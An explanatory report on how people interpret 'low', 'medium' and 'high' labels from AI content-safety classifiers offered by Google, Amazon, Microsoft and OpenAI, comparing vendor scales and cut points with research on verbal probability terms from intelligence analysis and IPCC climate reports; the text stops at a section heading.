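# How people read "low", "medium" and "high" risk labels from AI safety classifiers

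## Safety classifiers, their labels and the people who use them

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of content, usually text or an image, falls into a harmful category such as hate speech, harassment or encouragement of self-harm. Engineers also call it a moderation model or a guard model. Websites run these models on what their users post, and companies that build on AI chatbots run them on what people type and what the chatbot writes back. The people in charge often see the result as a single word, "low", "medium" or "high", and use it to decide whether to block the content, check it or let it through.

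The model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is typical. It accepts text and images. For each item it returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. A sample in OpenAI's *Moderation*, its guide to the service, shows one frame of a war film scoring 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and almost nothing for sexual content. The violence flag is on and the graphic-violence flag is off. These results don't settle whether to block the picture, since a film archive would want it and an app for small children probably wouldn't. OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

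### One comment, from score to decision

Suppose someone posts "I hate you! You are so stupid." under a newspaper article. The site's software sends the comment to a classifier, which returns a harassment score of 0.72. The software then compares the score with a set of cut points, the scores at which one label ends and the next begins, and labels the comment "medium". The score and label are invented for this example, but Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample output in which a harassment score of 0.716 is labeled "medium".

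A developer has usually decided months in advance what happens to a "medium" comment, based on what they expected "medium" content to be like. They chose a block threshold, the lowest label at which the software blocks content, and the software has applied it to everything since. Google's "Block some" setting blocks medium and high, so the comment is removed. "Block few" blocks only high, so the same comment is published, even though its score is unchanged.

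On other sites, a person makes the final decision. Coral, commenting software for news sites, compares each comment's toxicity score with a threshold. If a comment still scores too high after the commenter revises it, the software holds it in a queue, where a moderator sees the score next to the comment and accepts or rejects it. Coral gets its scores from Google's Perspective API, which will run only until December 31, 2026, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

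### Ways of being wrong

A classifier raises a false alarm when it flags benign content, and it makes a miss when it lets harmful content through. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on the same test items, about half of them harmful. Two of the models flagged a sentence in which the writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Another, OLMo-2-7B, passed "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Models that raise fewer false alarms tend to miss more harmful content. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the benign ones.

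The chance that a flagged item is harmful also depends on the base rate, the share of all content passing through a system that is harmful. When harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms even with a decent classifier. In Hu's test, GPT-5.4 mini had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%. At those rates, about 89% of the items it flags are harmful if half the test set is harmful. On a site with 100,000 comments, of which 1% are harmful, the model would catch 806 of the 1,000 harmful comments and also flag about 9,600 of the 99,000 benign ones, so about one flag in thirteen would be correct. Real comments are probably easier to classify than benchmark items, some of which researchers wrote to fool models, so the model might do better on a live site, but a low base rate would still reduce the share of flags that are correct.

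Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can rank items sensibly and still be poorly calibrated, because its scores can all be far too high. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident. In its earlier documentation, OpenAI told developers not to interpret its scores as probabilities, as someone points out in a reply to the Microsoft forum thread *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*.

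### Why "medium" need not be in the middle

"Low", "medium" and "high" are ordinal labels, which give the order of the categories but not the distance between them. Medals work the same way. A runner who finishes second gets silver, whether she was a tenth of a second or half a minute behind the winner.

Google's filter scores each item for how probable harm is and how severe it would be, then labels each score negligible, low, medium or high. In Google's sample outputs, a severity score of 0.19 is labelled "negligible", 0.285 is "low" and 0.308 is "medium". If those scores all come from one version of the filter (they may not, since Google ties the filter to the model version), the "low" band is less than 0.12 wide and "medium" starts no higher than 0.308. With four equal bands, "medium" would start at 0.5. The item that scored 0.308 for severity also scored 0.716 for probability, and both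 scores were labelled "medium" although they are more than 0.4 apart.

Some researchers space their labels evenly. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a study of classifiers for Southeast Asian languages, divides human ratings from 0 to 1 into equal thirds: safe, sensitive and harmful. Others tune a separate cut-off for each category of harm. In *PGuard* (2026), these range from 10% to 99%, so a score of 50% is far above the cut-off in one category and far below it in another. Readers can't tell from the label alone which kind of scale is behind it. Nor has anybody shown that equal steps in score are equal steps in harm, for example that going from 0.2 to 0.4 adds as much harm as going from 0.6 to 0.8.

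The order of the labels is fairly dependable. On the five-level scale of *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a guard model for text and images, the largest version chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time. Readers can mostly trust that "high" outranks "low" on that scale, but whether an item belongs in "medium" or an adjacent level is much less certain.

### Likelihood, severity and confidence

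A comment's label can refer to likelihood, severity or confidence. Likelihood is how probable it is that the comment is harmful. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Confidence is how sure the assessor is of the judgement, given the information available.

The newspaper comment's score of 0.72 is a likelihood, meaning that the comment is probably harassment. The comment is also rather mild. Microsoft, whose labels grade severity, uses the same sentence as its example of low-severity hate content and puts a threat to blow up a hospital under high-severity violence. Likelihood and severity don't always match, and either can be high while the other is low. Google's *Safety settings* contrasts "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would consider the second worse.

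Microsoft trained and tested its text models for these categories on eight languages, which do not include Swahili, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. The same insult written in Swahili could get the same label as the English version, but a careful reviewer would have less reason for confidence in that label.

People easily confuse the severity of content with a classifier's confidence that it belongs in a category. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who wants to allow mildly suggestive pictures asks whether a sexual-content score of 50% means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The developer is asking about severity, but the score measures the model's confidence that the picture belongs in the category at all, so a picture of either kind could get 50%.

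### Who acts on a label

Developers choose a setting once, for all traffic. With Google's filters, they set one threshold per harm category, which the software then applies automatically to every message. They have to choose without seeing the messages, and every choice involves a trade-off. Where the setting is a cut-off on the score, as in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), lowering it catches more borderline harm but causes more false alarms.

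Hu scores a moderator's errors as (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where lower is better. π is the base rate of harmful content, FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates, and λ is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. With harm at 5% of traffic and both errors weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B scores 0.12 and the larger Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.18, so OLMo-2-7B does better even though it misses more than half of all harmful content. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the scores become 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen2.5-32B does better. A "medium" label includes neither π nor λ, so the developer has to supply both.

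The reviewer judges one item at a time. A moderator working through Coral's queue can see the comment, so the score or label is one cue among several, and the moderator can overrule it. But the queue holds only what the classifier flagged, so a reviewer sees many false alarms and rarely a miss, and can get a distorted impression of how the classifier performs.

The policy lead reads totals and may never look at individual comments. Discourse, a maker of forum software, stores the classification of every new post so that administrators can run reports on them. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) tests a production filter that returns safe, low, medium or high, and measures safety mainly by the number of harmful responses users would see per conversation. A policy lead uses such figures to decide whether to tighten the rules or hire more reviewers. A rise in "high" labels might mean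 that users are behaving worse or that the vendor moved a cut point.

Totals can also mislead unless they are weighted by how common each harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused 70% of test prompts about sexual content and 77% of those about violence and extremism. Although these rates are similar, real users ask about sexual content far more often. After weighting for that, the estimated exposure is about 1.8% for sexual content and 0.18% for violence and extremism.

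### What intelligence and climate reports have to do with it

Much of the research on how people read words like these comes from intelligence analysis and climate science, where institutions have long issued fixed lists of them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out a seven-step scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015). "Likely" means 55–80% and "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, so these bands, too, differ in width. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. An event with a 60% chance is therefore "likely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC assessment.

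Both institutions also had to distinguish likelihood from confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that confidence isn't a probability. Such rules don't always work. The National Intelligence University found that the 2007 version of the American standards never defined confidence levels, and that analysts distinguished confidence from likelihood inconsistently.

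This situation resembles the newspaper site's. An expert picks a word from a short list and sends it to a reader who didn't do the analysis but has to act. Dhami (2018) points out that governments, armed forces and police make critical decisions from such reports, so poor communication can spoil even good analysis. A developer looking at "medium" in a settings menu is in much the same position, although the stakes per item are lower and there are far more items.

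The comparison with intelligence estimates is imperfect. An estimate usually concerns one event, and two analysts may mean different things by "likely". One version of a classifier applies the same cut points millions of times, so differences in interpretation come mostly from readers. Misreading a label also affects more decisions than misreading an estimate, because a developer who misreads "medium" repeats the mistake for every comment until somebody changes the setting.

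A more serious difference is that developers can test their labels. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that in the 1970s Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. A classifier is closer to the forecaster than to the analyst here, since people can check its labels against content whose status they already know. *FlexGuard* (2026), a classifier that gives scores from 0 to 100, comes with a procedure for trying candidate thresholds on a small set of examples that people have labelled and keeping the one that performs best. A developer who does that hardly needs to decide what "medium" means in English, and experiments on how people read "likely" would then be of little use in setting the threshold.

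It is less clear how many developers run their own tests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, lists the lack of thorough guidance as a major hurdle to using safety filters and says that developers have to run time-consuming evaluations themselves. One such evaluation found that Perspective API seemed to block more content in German than in other languages. Vendors don't always make testing easy, either. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the cut-offs that turn OpenAI's scores into flags are internal to the service, and OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. The older research therefore probably applies best to reviewers, who can't run a test for each item in the queue, and to developers who pick a setting by its name.

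## How moderation services turn a score into "low", "medium" or "high"

Vendors use "low", "medium" and "high" to mean different things, so a developer who picks a setting by its name needs to know what the name refers to. Google's filters for its Gemini models grade likelihood and severity separately, each as negligible, low, medium or high. Amazon Web Services offers similar filters, called Bedrock Guardrails, whose levels run from none to high and express confidence that a text or image is harmful, according to *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft grades only severity, as safe, low, medium or high.

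Another Google product, Model Armor, screens the prompts and responses of AI models, including models that run on other companies' clouds. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, low, medium and high are levels of confidence. Google therefore uses the same words for likelihood, severity and confidence.

| Service | Levels | What they grade | What "high" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini filters, likelihood | negligible, low, medium, high | likelihood | The content is very probably harmful |
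| Gemini filters, severity | negligible, low, medium, high | severity | The harm would be serious |
| Google Model Armor | low, medium, high | confidence | The filter is nearly certain of a violation |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | none, low, medium, high | confidence | The filter is confident that the content is harmful |
| Microsoft's content filters | safe, low, medium, high | severity | The content is extreme, such as a call for violence against a group |

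Confidence and likelihood are closer in meaning than the table suggests. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a reference page for programmers, says that a statement classified as hate with high confidence is very likely to be hateful. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, defines probability as the model's confidence that content belongs in a category. In an intelligence report, confidence is a separate judgement about how good the evidence is, which none of these levels expresses. For developers, then, confidence and likelihood are in practice two names for the same quantity, and the most important difference is between that quantity and severity.

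Microsoft gives the comment "I hate you! You are so stupid." a "low" rating because the insult is mild. Bedrock's insult filter would probably label it "high" because it is so plainly an insult. Both labels would be correct, since Microsoft's measures severity and Bedrock's measures confidence.

Google's reference pages don't always distinguish likelihood from severity. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* describes the likelihood level "high" as "High level of harm", which sounds like severity. In the reference for another of its Gemini services, Google describes the same level as a high chance that the content is unsafe, and adds that it doesn't indicate severity.

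### Microsoft's written levels

Microsoft describes what belongs at each level in each category and gives examples. Google's and AWS's guides don't. For hate, the "medium" example begins "Old people should not be hired to work", and the "high" example calls for wiping out an identity group. The "safe" example mentions race and killing, but only to object to police violence against Black people. A developer can use these examples to choose a cutoff without seeing a score.

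Microsoft's medium level for violence includes historical references to genocide, even when the writer doesn't endorse it, so a history forum that blocks "medium" might lose ordinary posts. It's hard to predict which ones, because Microsoft also lists history among the contexts that make violent terms safe. The example of low-severity self-harm content is a message in which someone whose friend has died says they are having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines severity by the consequences of showing the content to people, so "low" here means that reading the message would do other users little harm, however much danger the writer is in.

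Behind the four words is a finer scale. The text model grades severity from 0 to 7, and the service can merge neighbouring grades into pairs:

| Grade from the text model | Merged level | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | safe |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | low |
| 4 or 5 | 4 | medium |
| 6 or 7 | 6 | high |

Texts graded 4 and 5 therefore get the same label, but a text graded 3 gets a different one. Developers can ask for the full scale for text, but the image model supports only the shorter one. Microsoft publishes these boundaries, which divide grades of severity rather than probabilities. Its models choose among a fixed set of classes (multiclass classification), so a text can get a "medium" without anyone setting a cut point on a 0-to-1 score.

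A severity grade can also be wrong. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives an example of a false alarm in which the system flags "you are a good person" as hate at level 4. A moderator who saw only "medium" couldn't tell how sure the model was. Microsoft doesn't grade severity for some other checks. Its detectors for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) return only yes or no, according to Microsoft's *Content filter*.

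### Google's unpublished cut points

Google's guides to the Gemini filters don't give the cut-off scores between labels, but Google's sample outputs narrow them down. Likelihood scores of 0.110 and 0.229 are labeled negligible, 0.716 is medium and 0.954 is high. For severity, 0.190 is negligible, 0.285 is low, and 0.308 and 0.434 are both medium. If one set of cut-offs produced all of these labels, the cut-offs must fall in the following ranges.

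| Where the label starts | Likelihood score | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | between 0.229 and 0.716 | between 0.190 and 0.285 |
| Medium | between 0.229 and 0.716 | between 0.285 and 0.308 |
| High | between 0.716 and 0.954 | above 0.434 |

The start of "medium" severity is the only cut point that the samples locate closely. No likelihood sample is labelled "low", so "medium" likelihood could start at 0.3 or at 0.7. Four equal bands, with cut points at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would fit all the likelihood samples, but so would many other arrangements. The severity bands aren't equal, so a developer who guessed one set of cut points from the other could be badly wrong.

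Rounding makes the guess harder. Google's guide describes both scores as rounded to one decimal place, although the samples show many more. After rounding, the severity scores of 0.285 and 0.308 would both appear as 0.3, though one is labeled "low" and the other "medium".

The samples may also be out of date. An earlier version of Google's guide showed the harassment score of 0.716 below code that calls Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer version shows the same score, to the last digit, below code that calls Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google evidently changed the model's name without rerunning the example, so the score may come from a filter that newer models don't use.

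Developers on Google Cloud could estimate the cut points between labels by logging a few thousand ratings, because each rating includes both the score and the label. Google doesn't update the filter for a model version it has already released, so the estimates should hold until the developer switches models.

### What "block medium and above" does

Suppose a developer on Google Cloud chooses "block medium and above" for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. When Gemini writes a response, the filter gives it a likelihood score and a severity score in each category, converts each score to a label such as "low" or "medium", and compares the labels with the threshold. Under the method Google calls SEVERITY, either label can trigger a block, so medium severity triggers one even if the likelihood is low. Under the PROBABILITY method, only the likelihood counts.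 If any category reaches its threshold, the filter deletes the response's text and gives "SAFETY" as the reason the response stopped.

The method can change which categories trigger a block, as one of Google's samples shows. The filter blocked a response as dangerous content, with a likelihood of "high" and a severity of "medium". For hate speech, the same response had a negligible likelihood (0.110) but low severity (0.285). If the developer had set hate speech to "block low and above", the SEVERITY method would also have blocked the response for hate speech, despite the negligible likelihood. The PROBABILITY method would not have blocked it for hate speech.

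In Google's main guide, a threshold applies to "the probability score or the severity score". Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* is vaguer and bases the thresholds on probability "and/or" severity.

Google's pages also list different defaults for when the developer doesn't choose a method. The main guide lists SEVERITY, while Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, a reference page last updated in October 2025, lists the probability score. The reference page may describe an old rule, because Google no longer maintains it and, according to the earlier version of the guide, models older than Gemini 1.5 used PROBABILITY by default. Developers can avoid relying on the default by naming the method in their code.

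The Google Cloud console, the web page where people change settings without writing code, filters by likelihood only. "Block some" in the console and "block medium and above" in code can therefore treat the same response differently, though they look like the same setting. A response with low likelihood and medium severity passes the console filter but can be blocked in code, where the filter can also use severity.

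The Gemini Developer API, a separate route to the same family of models, also blocks on likelihood alone, so it can block a mild sentence and allow a more violent one. Suppose the filter gave Google's example "The robot punched me" a medium probability of being unsafe and "The robot slashed me up" a low one. The "Block some" setting would then block only the first. Google recommends careful testing for this reason, but developers on this route have less information to test with. According to Google's guide for app developers, the Developer API returns the likelihood word without a score, and only Google Cloud's service adds the two scores and the severity level.

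Many developers will see no labels because Google has turned these filters off by default from Gemini 2.5 onward. Google's reason is that the models are safe enough for most uses without them. Its protections against child sexual abuse material stay on. One part of the Google Cloud guide still lists "block medium and above" as the default, so a developer who read only that part could wrongly believe that a filter was running.

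Google Cloud's "off" and "block none" settings both block nothing, but only "block none" returns ratings. The developer can then decide what to block, which suits a company with its own moderation system. Google restricts access to "block none" for some models on Google Cloud.

The newer Interactions API, part of the Developer API, also reports blocks in a different format. A blocked request fails with HTTP 400, the general web error for a bad request, and the code "safety". In Google's example, the message gives harmful content as the reason but omits the category and level, so a developer couldn't tell whether the text had narrowly reached "medium" or was clearly "high". In AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out prompts, people can hold the pointer over the "Content blocked" message to see the category and probability.

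### When "high" blocks the most and when it blocks the least

Bedrock uses the words "none", "low", "medium" and "high" for both the filter's confidence and the filter's strength. A stronger filter blocks content at lower confidence.

| Filter strength | Content with no confidence of harm | Low-confidence content | Medium-confidence content | High-confidence content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
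| Low | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Medium | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| High | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |

A developer who wants to block only high-confidence cases has to set the filter strength to "low". Setting it to "high" also blocks cases the filter has low confidence about, so there will be more false alarms. AWS lets developers set different strengths for prompts and responses. Developers can also have the filter report what it detects without blocking anything, which is a safer way to find out what a setting does.

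Microsoft names each setting after the mildest content it flags. "Low" flags low severity and everything above it, while "high" flags only the most severe content. A developer who moved from Microsoft to Bedrock and kept "high" would go from the loosest active setting to the strictest.

Microsoft's table of settings describes "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive, which seems to be backwards, because "low" flags everything that "high" flags and more. Perhaps the writer meant that "high" flags content most selectively, but most readers would take "restrictive" to mean that users can post less. Google's guide for app developers correctly calls "block low and above" its most restrictive threshold.

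As with Microsoft's thresholds, a higher setting in Model Armor flags less content. "High" flags only content that the filter rates as almost certain to be a violation, while "low and above" flags anything with "even a slight indication" of one. Google recommends starting with "high" for hate speech and harassment, and advises against "low and above" for general content because it would block too much harmless material. Google gives more guidance than most vendors, but its overview explains these labels with more labels, rating the risk of false alarms as "very low", "moderate" or "high".

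Google's products also differ in what they do when a developer sets no threshold. According to the reference for a beta version of Model Armor's software, Google Cloud treats an unspecified confidence level as "low and above", the strictest option. With a recent Gemini model, an unspecified threshold means the filter is off.

### Services that return numbers

OpenAI's moderation service does not label its scores "low", "medium" or "high", so the developer has to decide what, if anything, counts as medium. OpenAI used to warn against reading the scores as probabilities, but it reversed this with the model it launched in September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) presents the scores as calibrated to more accurately represent the probability that content breaks the relevant policy. OpenAI's current guide describes them as the model's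 confidence that the input contains content in the category.

Calibration also lets developers keep the same threshold when the model changes, provided that 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation in both the old model and the new one. OpenAI made this argument to developers in a forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, and said it expected old thresholds to "work very similarly" with later models. But the current guide includes a warning about recalibration, so developers should probably test their thresholds again after each upgrade.

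Examples also narrow down the scores at which OpenAI flags content. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. OpenAI's film frame scored 0.38 for graphic violence and was not flagged for it. If the same version of the model judged both images, the cut point is lower for violence than for graphic violence, and a developer who assumed that every flag starts at 0.5 would be wrong at least about violence.

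Perspective API's toxicity scores estimate how many readers would find a comment toxic, whereas OpenAI's scores concern whether content breaks a policy or fits a category, so the same number from the two services needn't mean the same thing. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the conversation. A score of 0.8 is an estimate that about eight in ten readers would see the comment that way.

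That will soon matter to Perspective's users, who have to find a replacement before the service closes. Perspective API attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and it offers no direct help with the move. A news site that spent years finding the right toxicity threshold will have to find a new one elsewhere. If it moves to Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's filters, it will set that threshold by choosing a word such as "medium" instead of a number.

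### Why vendors use levels

SafeSearch, a feature of Google's Cloud Vision service, checks images for adult, violent and other sensitive content. It returns "very unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" or "very likely". According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*, Google groups likelihoods this way to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades".

Two things could keep Google's labels stable when it replaces a model. A small change in score usually doesn't change the label, so an image that moves from 0.82 to 0.86 may stay "likely". Engineers can also shift the cut points so that about the same images count as "likely" as before. Google doesn't explain which it relies on. Either way, a tiny change in score can change the label of an image close to a cut point, and a customer who sees only the label can't distinguish that from a large change.

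The names of the levels don't help a customer check a rating. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1p3beta1 API* defines "possible" as meaning that it is possible that the image belongs to the category, and it defines the other levels in the same way. In a blog post introducing the feature, Google Cloud suggests that an app might send images rated "possible" and above to human reviewers. Any change in what counts as "possible" would then change the reviewers' workload.

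Microsoft's reasons for using severity levels have more to do with people than with upgrades. *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Microsoft's older moderation service gave a yes or no for each type of content, while the current one has several levels. The *Transparency Note* gives the example of a children's game and a game for adults, which can use the same classifier if the children's game blocks content from a lower level. It also suggests that severity levels can support human oversight and help prevent people from relying too much on the system. That is plausible for a moderator who uses the levels to decide what to look at first, but Microsoft cites no test of it. A one-word label could equally well encourage a busy moderator to skip the content.

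Stability is easier to test, at least when a vendor runs two models side by side. In its *Vision release notes*, Google Cloud announced a new SafeSearch model in December 2024 and promised to support the old one for another 90 days before making the new one the default. During that time, a customer could have sent the same few thousand images to both models and counted how many ratings changed from "unlikely" to "possible".

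## What numbers people attach to probability words

In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

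Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed on the wording. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent admits that this shook him more than the chairman's misreading did. The board had reviewed and approved the text together without noticing that its members disagreed about how likely a war was. The office had issued 28 earlier estimates, and Kent wondered how many had the same flaw.

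Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of words and odds. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but the evidence in their reports was too rough for such fine distinctions. Their second chart started from the numbers and had only five levels. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought the precision was bogus, and he gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss the writer's exact meaning however carefully the writer picks the word.

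Readers disagreed less about some phrases than about "serious possibility". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion article to Kent's, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark asked them to give each of 41 expressions a number from 0 to 100, in steps of ten.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
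|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Being within 10 points is a loose standard, since two analysts would count as agreeing if one took "likely" to mean 60% and the other 80%. Even so, the professionals shared a rough sense of "likely" and "unlikely", but their answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. Policy officers generally chose lower numbers than analysts. For "serious possibility", though, their most common answer was higher, at 70%, so the State Department chairman may not have been typical.

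### Two official scales

American intelligence agencies and the IPCC now fix the numbers in advance. These are their full scales.

| Intelligence term | ODNI range | IPCC term | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |
| very likely | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
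| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| almost no chance | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On the ODNI scale, neighboring ranges touch only at their edges, so nearly every probability has one word. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so some probabilities have more than one. An event with a 93% chance is "very likely" on both scales, but an IPCC author could also call it "likely", because that range extends to 100%. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries of the IPCC's ranges are fuzzy.

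The overlap between "likely" and "very likely" is logical, just as "over 18" includes people over 65. But someone who reads "likely" in a report that also uses "very likely" will probably conclude that its writers didn't think the event was very likely. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspect that most people would find the overlap counterintuitive and confusing, though they had no data on it.

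ODNI makes its terms compulsory, but in The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The piece, which proposes four bands instead of seven, says analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely" anyway. If this one person's recollection is right, a reader who looks up "likely" in the official table may find a range that the writer never consulted.

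### What readers made of the IPCC's words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of whether readers understood the IPCC's probability words as intended. The 223 volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and about 60% were students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report, such as a statement that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" keep becoming more frequent. For each sentence, they moved a slider to show the probability they thought the IPCC intended, along with the lowest and highest values it could have meant.

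The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences. The second could also open the IPCC's table of words and ranges at any time. The third saw the IPCC's full range next to the probability word in each sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range of 5 or 10 points there.

| Word | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without a range in the sentence | Median answer with a range in the sentence |
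|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Psychologists call this regressive reading, which means reading a probability word as closer to 50% than its author meant. It was much stronger for words describing low probabilities. The median for "very likely" was 4 percentage points below the IPCC's range, while the median for "very unlikely" was 23 points above it. When the text didn't include the ranges, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same number.

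The volunteers' answers also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. When the sentences contained no ranges, 64% of the volunteers put at least one pair of words in the wrong order, for example by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely".

Access to the IPCC's table made little difference. Only 6% of the people who could open it gave a low-to-high range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Putting the ranges inside the sentences worked better, cutting the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who ranked the probability words in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. Among volunteers who saw the narrower ranges, the typical gap between their lowest and highest values for "very likely" was 11 points, compared with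 23 among those who saw the IPCC's full range.

The follow-up by Budescu, Por and Broomell used a nationally representative sample of Americans instead of people on a university campus, who may be unusual. The public also read the words regressively, as closer to 50% than intended, and numerical ranges beside the words again improved consistency and people's ability to tell the words apart.

In 2014 the same three researchers and Michael Smithson published a much larger study, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes it for the IPCC. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences, either with the IPCC's table or with the range printed beside each word. In every sample, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

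When readers had only the table, about 19% of their estimates for "very likely" and about 16% of those for "very unlikely" fell within the IPCC's ranges. Printing the ranges in the sentences roughly doubled these shares, to 37% and 32%. The gains were smaller for "likely" (38% to 48%) and "unlikely" (37% to 43%). Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), an article about the study, reports that the public read "very unlikely" as 41% on average, more than four times the IPCC's upper limit.

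### British and Chinese readers

The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so translators have to find words that convey the same probability in each. In *Lost in translation*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) gave the IPCC's seven phrases to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, without climate sentences or a table. They asked the students what probability an expert would mean by each phrase when describing a future event.

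Both groups gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's scale does, and the Chinese students' answers were closer still. The Chinese students' median was 86.5% for "virtually certain", 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely", the same as for "about as likely as not". They also disagreed more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers spanning 26 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the British students. Only two British students and no Chinese students gave answers that fit the IPCC's scale for all seven phrases.

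The researchers also found that the IPCC's Chinese report had mistranslated "unlikely" as a word that means "impossible". About half of the Chinese students gave that word a probability of zero. The researchers used a better translation when they compared countries.

They then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park in London and 105 in a park in the Chinese city of Jinan. The Chinese medians for "very likely" and "likely" were again 70% and 50%. The British did worse with the low-probability phrases. They read "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the Chinese did, and they disagreed more about what the phrases meant. One British participant explained that she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

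Culture and translation are hard to separate here. In an earlier study, Chinese speakers used *keneng*, the IPCC's Chinese word for "likely", for probabilities anywhere from 20% to 95%, so the Chinese readers may have understood their word correctly. Harris and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes, and suggest that a better translation might exist. Either cause would create the same problem for a multilingual moderation team, because two reviewers could see the same level under different words and expect different things from it.

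### A word as a curve

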